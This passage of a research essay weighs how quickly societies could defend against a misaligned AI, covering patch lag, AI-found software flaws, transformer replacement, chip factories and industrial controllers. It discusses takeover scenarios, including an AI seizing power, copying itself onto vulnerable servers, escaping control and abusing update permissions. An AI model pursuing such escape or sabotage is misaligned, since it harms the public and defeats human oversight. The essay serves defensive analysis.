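Cullen O'Keefe's reply, *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, makes the point about a single loss more generally. A misaligned AI needs an advantage only for long enough to take power permanently. Stronger neighbors have conquered or destroyed many societies, and it did not help those societies that their conquerors later had to defend themselves.

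O'Keefe also doubts that war deaths measure the balance between offense and defense. When defense is strong, wars can drag on and kill more people, as the First World War did. He suggests looking instead at territory, where the long-run trend is toward control by a few very large states. Tabarrok's explanation may also fail for AI. Human attackers have to fear their own weapons because their enemies usually copy them, but an AI that no longer needed human workers would not have to defend itself against a weapon that harms only living things.

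Tabarrok's evidence is still a good reason to distrust predictions of disaster that assume attackers will keep improving while defenders don't. Buterin finds much the same mistake in AI 2027. But a long record of survival is weak evidence about a new kind of attacker, and nobody could have compiled that record if an earlier swing in the attackers' favor had killed everyone.

### Institutions and the pace of defense

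Tabarrok's defenders respond because they benefit from doing so, but whether they respond quickly depends on their organizations. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that human and organizational change will limit the pace of AI's effects on society more than progress in the technology will. They regard AI as transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they reject the idea, which they find among AI executives and some of the industry's strongest critics, that superintelligence will remove these limits.

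Their example is medicine. Some people expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases soon, and others reply that clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials are the obstacle, but think the second group should also ask how to make them faster, for instance by testing some drugs in computer simulations or by changing how regulators work. One could also ask how to install Buterin's filters faster. Building codes, public budgets and a shortage of trained installers might each delay them, and governments can start to change all of these before any superintelligence exists.

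They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they do not want society to rely only on aligning AI or keeping it from people who would misuse it. They favor a broad range of defenses and call resilience "the most neglected component today". Buterin agrees, and would rather make the world harder to harm than hunt down every possible attacker. Kokotajlo prefers to decide case by case. He points out that societies deal with murder mainly by catching murderers, because they can't give everyone body armor. He also thinks the most powerful AI systems have to be trustworthy whatever other defenses exist.

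If Kapoor and colleagues are right about how slowly institutions act, both AI 2027 and Buterin's reply assume that change happens too quickly. Slow institutions would delay the misaligned AI in AI 2027, which gets its factories and weapons by persuading governments to hand them over. They would be less of an obstacle to an AI that acted without permission, but the people fitting filters in schools would still have to wait for approval.

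## How fast software fixes reach the machines that need them

The comparison between software and physical defense assumes that software fixes arrive quickly. A programmer can often write a fix within days, but it protects a machine only once it is installed. First, somebody has to find the flaw, confirm that it is real and report it to the program's developers, who write and release a patch. Users then test the patch and install it on each machine. AI has sped up the early steps far more than the late ones.

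### Finding flaws and writing patches

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested automated patching in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. The organizers inserted flaws into real open-source programs, and the finalists' systems, working without human help, found 54 of the flaws and patched 43. They took about 45 minutes on average to submit a patch.

By 2026, large software companies were releasing far more fixes than before. Firefox 150, released in April, contained 271 fixes for flaws that Anthropic's restricted Mythos model had found, according to the technology site devtake. Anthropic reported that a release from Palo Alto Networks, which makes firewalls, had over five times the usual number of patches, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October (Krebs on Security, *Microsoft Patches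 More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, 2026) and at least 1,000 more in its November release (Kershaw, *This Week In Security*, 2026).

These totals cover released fixes, which may still be missing from millions of machines. Microsoft bundles many fixes into each monthly update, so users don't have to install each one separately. But a larger update changes more code at once, which gives users more to test.

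Progress is slower in open-source software, whose maintainers are often volunteers. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing has given selected companies and open-source developers access to Mythos so that they can look for flaws. Anthropic also searches open-source programs itself. When a model produces a possible flaw, an outside security firm tries to reproduce it, judges how serious it is and writes a report for the maintainers. Anthropic sends other reports directly, without that check. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for November 2:

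| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step", and most of the possible flaws have not been reviewed. Patching reported flaws also takes time, and maintainers had patched only about 12% of them. In May, the same dashboard showed 1,596 reports and 97 patches, according to a message that Openwall (2026) published. The number of reported flaws without a patch roughly tripled in less than six months, from 1,499 to 4,458. Many of the reports are recent, so some of those patches may need more time. Anthropic normally gives maintainers 90 days before it publishes the details of a flaw, and can add 14 more if they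 are close to a fix, as VulnCheck explains.

VulnCheck, a company that sells data about software flaws, got a bleaker count from Anthropic's ledger, a public list of individual findings. Its researcher Patrick Garrity counted 217 flaws marked "fixed" and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that the ledger had gained only 15 fixes since September.

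KIberblick's German article *Glasswing* (2026) explains most of the difference. Anthropic's total of 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, but only 217 of these have the status "fixed" in the ledger. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the dashboard showed 421 patches in September. By Anthropic's count, then, maintainers released 208 more patches in two months, so the claim that repairs have almost stopped looks wrong. But on either count, most of the reported flaws still have no patch.

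Some reported flaws do not need a patch. The curl project, which maintains a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic because they did not describe security flaws, and confirmed six, all of low severity. Garrity also found that, among flaws assessed by both Claude and the maintainers of the affected software, Claude rated 91.5% critical or high, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. The backlog is therefore less dangerous than its size suggests, but false alarms take up time that maintainers could spend on serious flaws.

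More careful checking may help. KIberblick, which runs its own AI search for flaws and checks each finding before reporting it, says developers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it reported, although its project is tiny compared with Anthropic's.

### From a released patch to a protected machine

Patch lag is the delay between the release of a fix and its installation on the machines that need it. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* gives the best-known figures on how quickly organizations fix flaws. They cover only flaws that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lists as already used by attackers. In 2025, organizations fully fixed 26% of these flaws, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. The figures come from more than 13,000 organizations, according to the news site CyberScoop.

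The 43 days cannot be the median for all the flaws, because organizations had not finished fixing most of them. It presumably covers only the flaws they did finish fixing, so fixes are slower overall than the figure suggests. But if a full fix means fixing every affected machine, one forgotten server leaves a flaw counted as unfinished, even when thousands of other machines are safe.

*The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026) is by Qualys, which sells software for managing flaws and supplied data to Verizon. It treats each flaw on each machine as a separate case, follows the case from the day CISA listed the flaw, and keeps unfixed cases in the count. The table gives the share still unfixed.

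| Days after CISA listed the flaw | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 70.7% | 60.0% | 68.1% |
| 28 | 34.8% | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| 91 | 19.4% | 14.6% | 20.6% |
| 364 | 7.3% | 5.1% | 9.0% |

These figures can be consistent with Verizon's. Organizations eventually fixed about 91% of the cases in 2025 but fully fixed only 26% of the flaws, and a flaw is fully fixed only when every affected machine has the fix. Suppose an organization has ten machines with the same flaw, each with a 91% chance of getting the fix within a year. If these chances were independent, the organization would fix all ten only 39% of the time (0.91^10 ≈ 0.39). Machines in the same organization often get their updates together, which would raise that share, but a large organization may have thousands of affected machines, which would lower it.

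Qualys also gives a median of nine days from detecting a flaw on a machine to fixing it, counting only machines that were eventually fixed. The median was the same in 2024 and 2025, but the number of cases to fix rose 78% in a year, to 527 million. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, argues that more staff and better tools for manual patching are no longer enough, and that organizations should automate the work. Abbasi leads threat research at Qualys, which sells such automation, but the increased workload is a good reason to take the argument seriously.

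None of these figures measures patch lag exactly. CISA may list a flaw weeks or months after attackers first use it, and the patch may have come out well before the listing. A machine that gets the fix a week after the listing could have gone unpatched for much longer than a week after the fix came out. The data end in 2025, before the surge in AI-found flaws, and delays since then could be longer. But an unpatched machine is not always exposed, because administrators can block access to it or turn off the vulnerable feature while they wait.

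### Attacks that come before the patch

Time to exploit is the number of days between a patch becoming available and attackers' first known use of the flaw. It is negative if the attack came first. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), the annual report of Google's security consulting business, Mandiant, gives an estimated mean of minus seven days for 2025. The average in 2018 was 63 days, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

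The figure leaves out flaws that attackers never used, which are the great majority. Qualys estimates that fewer than 1% of published flaws give attackers a confirmed, working way to break in remotely. The figure also leaves out attacks that nobody noticed. Mandiant (2026) draws its metrics from its own investigations of targeted attacks, so they may not represent what happens to a typical small business.

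A few extreme cases can also pull the mean far down. If attackers used nine flaws five days after the patch and a tenth flaw 115 days before it, the mean would be minus seven days, even though nine of the ten patches came before the attacks. Real timings vary widely. Qualys studied 52 mostly high-profile flaws and found that attackers had used half of them before public disclosure, one of them 182 days before. For 88% of the 52, organizations took longer to fix the flaw than attackers took to use it.

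Mandiant's minus seven days and Verizon's 43 cannot be combined into a typical exposure window of 50 days, because they describe different sets of flaws and start from different events. The window is clearer for a single flaw. Qualys found that attackers had a working attack on WinRAR, a program for opening compressed files, 110 days before the flaw became public in 2023. Organizations took another 137 days on average to fix it, for an average window of 247 days. About 15% of the vulnerable systems still lacked the fix a year after disclosure.

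Installing the fix on the day of disclosure would have removed 137 of those days. To remove the other 110, defenders would have had to find the flaw before the attackers did. AI that searches for flaws can help most here, especially if developers use it before they release a program, because no machines need updating at that point.

Once a flaw is public, defenders may have only hours to fix it. Markovic (2026) reported in *OpenSSH flaw exploited in the wild just hours after disclosure (CVE-2026-123158)* that in November 2026, attackers began using a flaw in OpenSSH, a tool for logging in to computers remotely, within nine hours of its disclosure. The flaw affected accounts without passwords on one variety of Linux, so it posed little risk to most users, but few organizations could have tested and installed a patch that quickly.

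AI is not the main reason attackers were already so fast in 2025. Kutscher writes that Mandiant attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to human and systemic failures, and does not regard 2025 as the year when breaches resulted directly from AI. AI could further shorten the time attackers need, and a misaligned AI that found software flaws itself would have no reason to wait for anyone to publish them.

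### Why testing may matter more than writing

Organizations have good reason to hesitate before installing a patch, because it can stop other programs from working. The nine arguments Lohn collected for an offensive advantage include that defense has to be reliable and that it involves more bureaucracy than attack. An attacker whose program crashes on a fifth of the machines can still use the rest, but a hospital cannot accept an update that crashes on a fifth of its machines.

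AI may help defenders more by testing updates than by writing them, because testing usually takes longer. An AI could install an update on a copy of an organization's systems, run the programs that employees use every day and report anything that stopped working.

Such tests are reliable only if the copy is accurate. An organization that does not know which old programs it depends on cannot easily reproduce them. Somebody also still has to take responsibility for installing the update. An AI with permission to install updates everywhere would be a serious danger if it were misaligned, because it could change every machine it was supposed to protect. Requiring human approval reduces that danger but brings back some of the delay.

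Qualys found that in each of the four years it studied, organizations had not fixed 58% to 63% of cases a week after detecting them. It attributes this to testing, limited maintenance periods and the order in which machines have to receive updates, and compares the resulting limit to the speed of light. That comparison goes too far, because the share of cases still unfixed 28 days after CISA's listing fell by almost eight percentage points between 2023 and 2024, before rising again. A company can also change its approval rules or schedule maintenance more often, even if few have done so.

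### Browsers, cloud services and old software

Some software avoids most of these delays. Modern browsers download their own updates and install them when the user restarts the browser. A company that runs a cloud service updates its own servers, so its customers have nothing to install. The company can also test an update on a few servers first and reverse it if something goes wrong. WinRAR did not update itself, so its users had to learn about the new version and install it.

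Many organizations depend on old software that is much harder to update. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, call them "trailing-edge organizations". They have too few security staff and often fail to install patches promptly. Murphy and Stone cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. Some of those businesses may not follow their policy, so the share that actually updates within two weeks may be lower.

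This neglect can be rational. Human attackers have limited time, so a small company may expect them to choose a richer target. Murphy and Stone argue that AI will remove much of this protection by making each attack cheaper, which will make it worthwhile to attack companies that were never worth attacking before. They expect many companies to invest in better defenses only after serious damage. Attackers who want disruption rather than money may never have cared how rich a target is.

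Large companies and widely used programs also have these delays. Qualys found that organizations took an average of 263 days to fix a flaw in the software that runs many Cisco network devices, and 459 days for one in ActiveMQ, which passes messages between programs. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) reports that in nearly every category of product, more than half of the affected equipment remained unfixed. Tenable also sells security software, and its figures cover only flaws that attackers have used. Some systems are even harder to update, such as controllers in plants that cannot stop for an update.

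Software defenses are therefore faster to deploy than physical ones, but by less than the speed of writing a patch suggests. Developers can often produce a fix in days or less, but organizations commonly take weeks or months to install it everywhere, and some machines never receive it. Much of that time is spent waiting for people to test, approve and schedule the work. In an emergency, managers can suspend a rule, disconnect a vulnerable machine or install an update overnight and accept the risk that something breaks, but they have no similar way to get a transformer when none is available.

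The risk from a misaligned AI also depends on which machines remain vulnerable. To copy itself, the AI would need powerful computers, most of which are in data centers whose owners can afford to patch quickly, but an old server might be enough for it to disrupt a hospital or a water company. Better software security could make it harder for the AI to escape while leaving many essential services almost as exposed as before.

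## Replacing large transformers

A destroyed transformer is hard to replace quickly because the replacement usually has to be built first. Power companies order large transformers one at a time, and in recent years they have waited two years or more for delivery. A city would usually get its power back before the replacement arrived, although people sometimes quote these waits as if they were the length of the blackout. In an emergency, a factory could also build a transformer much sooner.

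Transformers change the voltage of electricity. The energy a wire loses as heat is proportional to the square of the current, so raising the voltage tenfold lets the wire carry the same power with a tenth of the current and a hundredth of the loss. Power companies therefore raise the voltage to send electricity long distances and lower it again near their customers. Inside a transformer, two sets of copper windings surround a steel core. Alternating current in one set creates a changing magnetic field in the core, which produces a voltage in the other. The ratio of the two voltages equals the ratio of the number of turns in each set, so with 1,000 turns in the first and 400 in the second, 345,000 volts become 138,000.

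The US Department of Energy (DOE) counts a transformer as large if it can handle at least 100 megavolt-amperes (MVA) (*Large Power Transformers and the U.S. Electric Grid*, 2014). One MVA is roughly a megawatt, so 100 MVA would cover the average use of about 80,000 American homes. The largest can weigh 400 tons and take up as much space as a two-story house, according to Fortune's *America’s grid upgrade hinges on a 400-ton machine designed in the 1800s* (2026).

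### Why each one takes months to build

A large transformer must suit the voltages of the lines it connects, the power it will carry and the space at its site. Buyers also differ in how much they will pay for a machine that wastes less electricity. DOE cites an industry estimate that manufacturers build about 1.3 transformers per design. If so, they use at least 70% of designs only once. A spare for one site may therefore be useless at another, and manufacturers have little reason to keep finished machines in stock.

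Before ordering, a power company inspects manufacturers and decides which may bid, which can take several years. In an emergency, it would presumably choose a manufacturer it had already approved. Engineers then design the transformer, and workers build the core from thin layers of electrical steel, which loses little energy when its magnetism keeps reversing. According to DOE, a transformer of 300 to 500 MVA needs 85 to 110 tons of this steel, and the United States has only one producer.

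After fitting the windings to the core, workers dry them, because moisture weakens the insulation. The tank must be ready before the drying ends, or the insulation will start to absorb moisture again. Workers complete the final assembly in very clean conditions, and engineers then test the finished transformer.

A new transformer still has to reach the site. Workers drain the oil and remove the outer parts, but what remains can weigh two or three times as much as a railroad's normal maximum load. It has to travel on one of the few special railcars or on a road trailer. DOE describes one with 192 wheels that takes up two lanes. Each state along the route has to issue a permit, and officials may first have to inspect the bridges.

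### How long buyers wait

In 2010, American manufacturers delivered large transformers 5 to 12 months after the order, and foreign manufacturers took 6 to 16 months. *Supply shortages and an inflexible market*, by Chopra and Boucher of the consulting firm Wood Mackenzie, puts the average wait at around 50 weeks in 2021 and 120 weeks in 2024, with a range of 80 to 210 weeks for large units. The firm's survey for the second quarter of 2025, reported in *Making the connection* (2025), found an average of 128 weeks for power transformers, 10 weeks less than in the previous quarter, and 143 weeks for generator step-up transformers, which raise the voltage at power stations.

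Figures for 2026 come from other analysts and are hard to compare with that survey. The consulting firm PwC puts the wait for high-capacity units at up to four years, according to ESS News' *US transformer market faces severe supply constraints*. The head of Hitachi Energy, the world's largest transformer manufacturer, gave a maximum wait of 40 months in S&P Global's *No peak demand in sight for booming power grid demand* (2026). Fayyaz (2026), in *24+ Month Lead Times*, reports 48 to 60 months in Europe but only about 12 in Asia-Pacific. Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* gives more than 24 months for the largest units, and the trade site Power Peak Digest adds that Rystad found waiting times had grown little further over the past year.

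Four years is therefore the long end of the range. An American buyer in 2026 will probably wait two to three years for a large transformer.

The main cause is rising demand. Between 2019 and 2025, American demand for generator step-up transformers rose by 274%, and demand for the transformers in substations, where lines of different voltages meet, rose by 116%. New power plants, aging equipment and data centers all contributed. Manufacturers have been slow to expand because, as Chopra and Boucher explain, a new factory can take decades to pay for itself, and full order books already bring them higher profits.

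### The queue and the build

Most of a two-year lead time is spent waiting for a production slot. ESS News reports that some buyers now pay extra to reserve a slot before they have settled on a site. Manufacturers can't finish designing a custom-built transformer until they know the site, so the wait starts long before any real work does. The 12-month wait in the Asia-Pacific region also suggests that manufacturers do not need four years to build a transformer.

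A buyer who moves to the front of a factory's queue may still have to wait for parts. Fayyaz estimates that factories for large transformers run at about 70% of capacity worldwide, which suggests that factory space is not the only shortage. Some of the idle capacity may be in the wrong region, but parts are scarce too. A late bushing, the insulated connector that carries current through the tank wall, can hold up an otherwise finished transformer. DOE reported in 2014 that some bushings took up to five months to arrive.

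Patrick Tarver, a broker who sells transformers, denies that there is a shortage. In POWER's *Transformers in 2026*, he says he can deliver a standard substation transformer 12 to 14 months after the customer approves the drawings, and he blames power companies for considering only familiar suppliers. Tarver has an obvious interest in saying so, and POWER found the claim hard to check, but his figure is close to how long buyers waited before the shortage.

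Manufacturers have sometimes worked much faster. SPX, an American manufacturer, designed, built, tested and delivered a 33 MVA transformer in 13 weeks after other customers agreed to change their schedules. ABB designed and built what was effectively an 80 MVA transformer for an Australian power station in less than three months, and had it running by January 2010. These examples may not be typical of large transformers, because both machines are below DOE's threshold for a large transformer and companies tend to publicize their successes.

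DOE says a large transformer takes more than six months to manufacture. An emergency order would therefore probably take 6 to 12 months if the manufacturer gives it priority and has the parts, compared with about 29 months for the average order in 2025. A smaller transformer might take three months.

This estimate is for one machine, or a few. If many transformers fail at once, the emergency orders form a queue of their own. Let *B* be the time needed to build one, *L* the number of new machines required, and *r* the number that factories can finish each month once production is under way. The last replacement is ready after about

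*B* + *L*/*r*

Suppose that *B* is 9 months and factories can finish four emergency orders a month. These figures are invented.

| New transformers needed | Time until the last is ready |
|---|---|
| 4 | 10 months |
| 40 | 19 months |
| 200 | 59 months |

Replacing 4 transformers would take much less than the quoted lead time, and replacing 200 would take much more. The number of transformers that factories could divert is uncertain, but Fayyaz estimates that North America retires about 2.1% of its transformers each year. If that rate also holds for large ones, postponing a year's retirements would free enough new machines to replace a sudden loss of about 2% of the fleet. Factories could also divert machines meant for new power plants and data centers, but many of those would not fit where they were needed because manufacturers designed them for other sites.

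### Keeping the power on without a new transformer

In April 2013, an attack on the Metcalf substation in California damaged 17 transformers. Grid operators rerouted power and avoided a major blackout. Crews repaired the damage and returned the substation to service in 27 days, whereas new transformers would have taken many months to arrive.

Rerouting works because planners design the grid to survive the loss of any single major component, and it can often survive more when demand is low. During the wait for a new transformer, the grid has less capacity left for the next failure, but customers may lose power for only a small part of that time, or not at all. Each further loss leaves fewer routes, and at some point operators have to ration electricity.

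Ukraine reached that point in the winter of 2022–23. Russia began mass strikes on the power system in October 2022. By the following spring, the strikes had damaged or destroyed 42 of the 94 most important high-voltage transformers in the territory Ukraine controlled, according to the United Nations Development Programme and the World Bank. Millions of people lived with scheduled blackouts. Yet in April 2023, six months after the strikes began, Ukraine had enough electricity to resume exports.

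Repair crews achieved this with spare equipment, salvaged parts and foreign donations. Lithuania could send compatible large transformers because part of its grid runs at 330,000 volts, as Ukraine's does. Most of Ukraine's western neighbors use other voltages. The sharp wartime fall in demand for electricity also helped. Later strikes did more damage to power stations, and long blackouts returned in 2024. Ukraine's experience is good evidence that a country can restore much of its supply long before it has replaced every transformer, but also that a persistent attacker can undo the repairs.

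Some transformers are designed to be moved quickly. In the US Recovery Transformer trial of 2012, a group that included ABB and the Department of Homeland Security tested a spare for extra-high-voltage substations. Large grids carry electricity as three alternating currents, and one big transformer normally handles all three. The group instead used three 200 MVA units, one for each current, because smaller units are easier to transport. According to ABB, the group moved and installed them in less than a week, compared with several months for a normal large transformer.

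The trial was planned, and the group had chosen the substation in advance, so a replacement in a real emergency would probably take longer. The spare had also been built before the timing began. A modular design can save months of transport and installation, but it shortens the wait for manufacturing only if somebody has already bought the units.

### How many losses could spares cover?

American power companies also share spares. Since 2006, the Spare Transformer Equipment Program has required each member to keep a set number of transformers and to sell them to a member in need. The duty to sell applies only after a terrorist attack that leads the president to declare an emergency. Sabotage by a misaligned AI with no human group behind it might not count as terrorism, and it might not be clear at first who was responsible. Members could still help one another voluntarily. Grid Assurance,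 a company that stores spares for its subscribers, covers a wider range of disasters, including cyberattacks.

Planning rules partly address the problem. *TPL-001-5 spare equipment strategy data request* (2026), from PJM, a grid operator in the eastern United States, describes a standard for equipment with a lead time of a year or more. If a company's spares might not cover the loss of such equipment, planners must study how the grid would perform without it. At the average wait in 2021, many transformers would have fallen just below the one-year threshold, but most large ones are now well above it. However, the standard does not require companies to have a firm solution, as noted in *Material and equipment unavailability* by MRO, one of the regional organizations that oversee the reliability of the North American grid.

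The total number of spares is a poor guide to how many losses they could cover, because a spare has to match the type of transformer it replaces. Suppose a group of companies owns 20 spares, four for each of five types of transformer, and loses ten transformers. If it loses two of each type, it can replace all ten. If all ten are of the same type, it can replace only four, although 16 spares remain in storage. More standardized designs would help because each spare could serve more sites.

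No public inventory shows how many usable spares of each type the United States has, or how quickly crews could move many of them at once, and publishing a detailed one could help an attacker. The Metcalf attack shows that a grid can cope with serious damage at one substation. Ukraine coped with damage to dozens of transformers, but with a great deal of foreign help and long blackouts. There is no comparable experience of losing hundreds at once, and outsiders cannot tell how many more than a few dozen transformers the American spares could replace.

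### What AI could shorten

The average wait in 2025 was 128 weeks, or 896 days. This example assumes that design and paperwork take 90 of those days, that making, testing and moving the transformer take 275, and that the other 531 are spent in the queue. The table uses the speed-up formula to show how the wait would change if AI did the design and paperwork 100 times faster.

| | Without AI | With AI |
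|---|---|---|
| Normal place in the queue | 896 days | about 807 days |
| Front of the queue | 365 days | about 276 days |

Moving to the front of the queue saves about six times as many days as AI does. For a normal order, AI may save no time, because engineers can finish the design while the buyer waits for a slot. AI helps more in an emergency, when there is no queue and the design work delays delivery. Even then, AI could make the order at most 1.33 times faster (365/275) unless it also shortened the physical work.

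AI could be more useful in deciding what to do with the transformers that already exist. After a large attack, engineers would have to work out which spares could go where, including imperfect matches that could run safely at reduced power for a while. They would also have to plan routes for moving the heavy transformers and decide which factory orders to postpone. AI could compare thousands of plans in the time a team of engineers needs for a few, although governments and power companies would still have to agree on who gets a spare first.

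AI could also help predict ordinary failures. *Innovation for the transformer supply chain* (Pereira, 2026) describes a project to develop a sensor that continuously monitors a transformer's oil. *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion* (Tuddenham, 2026) reports that researchers at Johns Hopkins University recommend cheap sensors that track how heavily each transformer is loaded. If AI could spot early signs of a fault in such data, companies could repair a transformer or order a new one before it failed. They would then use up fewer spares, although an attack might give no such warning.

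None of this would create more electrical steel, or more places to wind and dry transformers. Pereira also describes research into new core steels, which AI might speed up, but Fayyaz notes that new production lines for core steel take years to start up. Hitachi expects to open a large transformer factory in Virginia by 2028, and Walton (2026), in *Hitachi to double US production of small and medium-sized power transformers*, reports that another is on the way in Mississippi for units of 10 to 160 MVA.

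Forecasts differ on whether this will be enough. In *Mind the gap*, Boucher, Thomas and Mendrek-Laske expect the American shortage of generator step-up transformers to shrink from more than 700 in 2025 to 140 by 2030. The Johns Hopkins researchers estimate that the United States will have almost 15% too few transformers over the next four years if demand for electricity stays high, and about 25% too few if a trade disruption also cuts off materials. If demand grows only modestly, they expect there to be enough transformers.

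Even if supply matched demand, manufacturers might have little spare capacity in an emergency. A manufacturer earns nothing from a production line kept idle in case of an attack, so someone else would have to pay for it.

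## Chip factories and industrial machinery

Defenders would rarely need a new chip factory, which usually takes two to four years to build. If they needed more chips of an existing design, a working factory could usually make them within six months. If a chip had a design flaw, the manufacturer might take anywhere from a few weeks to more than a year to ship a corrected version, depending on the flaw.

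### Building or repairing a chip factory

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, has built similar factories in Taiwan and the United States. It broke ground in Tainan, Taiwan, in January 2018 and was making chips there in volume about 27 months later. It began construction in Arizona in April 2021 and began making chips there in volume in late 2024, about 43 months later.

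TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said in January 2025 that building in Arizona took at least twice as long as in Taiwan, and largely blamed permits. The ratio for these two factories is only about 1.6, although counting the time before groundbreaking might raise it. TSMC also had trouble finding American workers experienced in installing chipmaking machines. The gap used to be smaller. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021) found that factories begun between 1990 and 2020 took an average of 736 days in the United States and 654 in Taiwan, but the American average had risen to 918 days by the 2010s.

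Business decisions can add more delay than construction does. Intel broke ground on a factory in Ohio in 2022 and planned to open it in 2025. In February 2025 it postponed the opening to 2030 or 2031, to save money and wait for more demand. A government in an emergency could pay for a factory and waive the permits, which might bring an American project close to the Taiwanese pace of about two years.

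Much of that time goes into obtaining and installing machines. The most advanced chips need machines that print patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines. Buyers have typically waited 12 to 18 months for one, and ASML sold just 44 in 2024. The newest type arrives in about 250 crates, and 250 engineers need around six months to install it. A company can order its machines before it has a building to put them in. If construction takes 15 months, delivery 18 and installation 6, ordering the machines when construction starts gets the factory ready for its first test runs in 24 months rather than 39.

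A damaged factory can recover much sooner than a new one can open. In March 2021, a fire damaged 23 machines at a Japanese factory owned by Renesas, which makes many of the chips in cars. Renesas restarted production within a month and returned to its previous output after about three months. Most of the factory had survived, and carmakers and equipment suppliers sent people to help. Recovery would take longer if an attack ruined several of ASML's machines, or hit several factories that then needed the same replacements.

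### Making more chips and correcting their flaws

Chips start as thin discs of silicon, called wafers, which go through hundreds of steps as the factory builds the chips up layer by layer. The Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, puts the average time at about 12 weeks, or 14 to 20 weeks for advanced chips. Packaging and testing can add another six weeks. Wafers spend much of this time waiting for the next machine, so a factory can rush an urgent batch by moving it to the front of each queue, which delays other customers' orders. AI might schedule the machines better, but the wafers would still have to go through every step.

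To correct a flaw in a chip's design, engineers find the cause, change the design and check that the change works. They then order new masks, the stencils that carry the chip's pattern, and the factory makes another batch. The factory builds the transistors before the wiring that connects them, so if only the wiring has to change, it can use wafers that already have their transistors, which saves many weeks.

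In 2011, Intel corrected a flaw in a chip by changing only its wiring. The company announced at the end of January that the chip, which supported its new processors, could make some connections to disk drives fail over time. It began shipping the new version about two weeks later and expected to meet full demand in April. It estimated the cost of repairs, replacements and lost sales at about $1 billion.

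AI could probably help more by finding flaws in chips before production than by correcting them faster afterward. In a 2024 survey of chip designers by Siemens, which sells software for checking designs and so has an interest in the problem, and the Wilson Research Group, only 14% of projects had a first version that was good enough to produce. Each extra version can take months in the factory. Catching the flaw in time would save all of those months, but a faster redesign would not, because the new version would still have to go through the factory.

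### Which hardware flaws can software fix?

The transistors and wiring of a chip cannot be changed once it is in a computer. If the chip has a flaw, software can sometimes turn off the faulty feature, avoid using it or limit what it exposes. This often slows the computer, because designers usually added the feature to make it faster.

Meltdown, a flaw that researchers disclosed in January 2018, affected most Intel processors of the previous two decades. These processors save time by starting work before they have checked that a program is allowed to do it. The flaw let a program read secrets from memory reserved for the operating system. Operating system developers responded by hiding most of that memory while ordinary programs were running, which makes the computer do extra work whenever it switches between a program and the operating system. Microsoft expected this to slow PCs from 2016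 or later by less than 10%, too little for most users to notice, and to slow older machines more.

Intel learned about the problem in mid-2017, and its first processors with built-in protection reached customers in the second half of 2018. So the hardware fix took more than a year and helped only people who bought a new computer. The software fix protected existing computers much earlier, once their owners installed it.

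Apple cannot patch checkm8, a flaw in hundreds of millions of iPhones that a researcher published in September 2019. The flaw is in the first program the phone runs when it starts. To prevent tampering, Apple stores that program in memory that cannot be rewritten. Every affected phone, from the iPhone 4S to the iPhone X, will always have the flaw. The danger is limited because an attacker needs physical access to the phone, and restarting it removes the attacker's changes. Apple's newer chips do not have the flaw, so it disappears as people replace their phones.

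People replace phones every few years, but industrial equipment can stay in use for decades.

### Machines that outlive their software

Power stations, water works and factories depend on programmable logic controllers, small computers that open valves, start pumps and monitor machines. The US standards agency NIST gives a typical lifetime of 10 to 15 years for industrial control equipment, compared with 3 to 5 years for office computers, and many controllers last longer. Replacing a working controller brings little benefit to a plant whose pumps and turbines will run for another 20 years. The new controller might not work with the old machinery, and engineers would have to test everything again.

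Industrial machinery can be difficult to update. *Cybersecurity's Bottleneck*, an opinion piece by a security architect who has worked in manufacturing, cites controllers whose manufacturer has gone out of business and devices that lose their safety certification if anyone changes the software. The operator of a water system cannot switch off a pumping station during a heat wave to test a patch.

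Many plants save their updates for a planned shutdown. American nuclear power stations, for example, usually stop to refuel every 18 or 24 months. If a patch comes out at a random time in an 18-month cycle and has to wait for the next stop, the average wait is nine months, however quickly the patch was written.

Good figures on patching delays in industrial systems are scarce, but many known flaws remain unfixed. Claroty, which sells security software for industrial equipment, examined almost a million industrial devices for its *State of CPS Security 2025*. About 12% had at least one flaw that attackers were already known to use, and 40% of the organizations studied had some devices with an insecure connection to the internet. Some of these devices will never receive a patch. The FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic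 Controllers* (2026) notes that manufacturers stop releasing security updates for a device once it reaches the end of its supported life, and that attackers routinely look for such devices.

### Waiting for turbines and switchgear

The machines take far longer to replace than their controllers. Bobby Noble, who manages gas turbine research at the Electric Power Research Institute, says the wait is more than five years for a large gas turbine and 18 to 36 months for a smaller one (Noble, in *5 year waits and rising costs*). On average, a turbine ordered in 2026 would not start operating until 2031.

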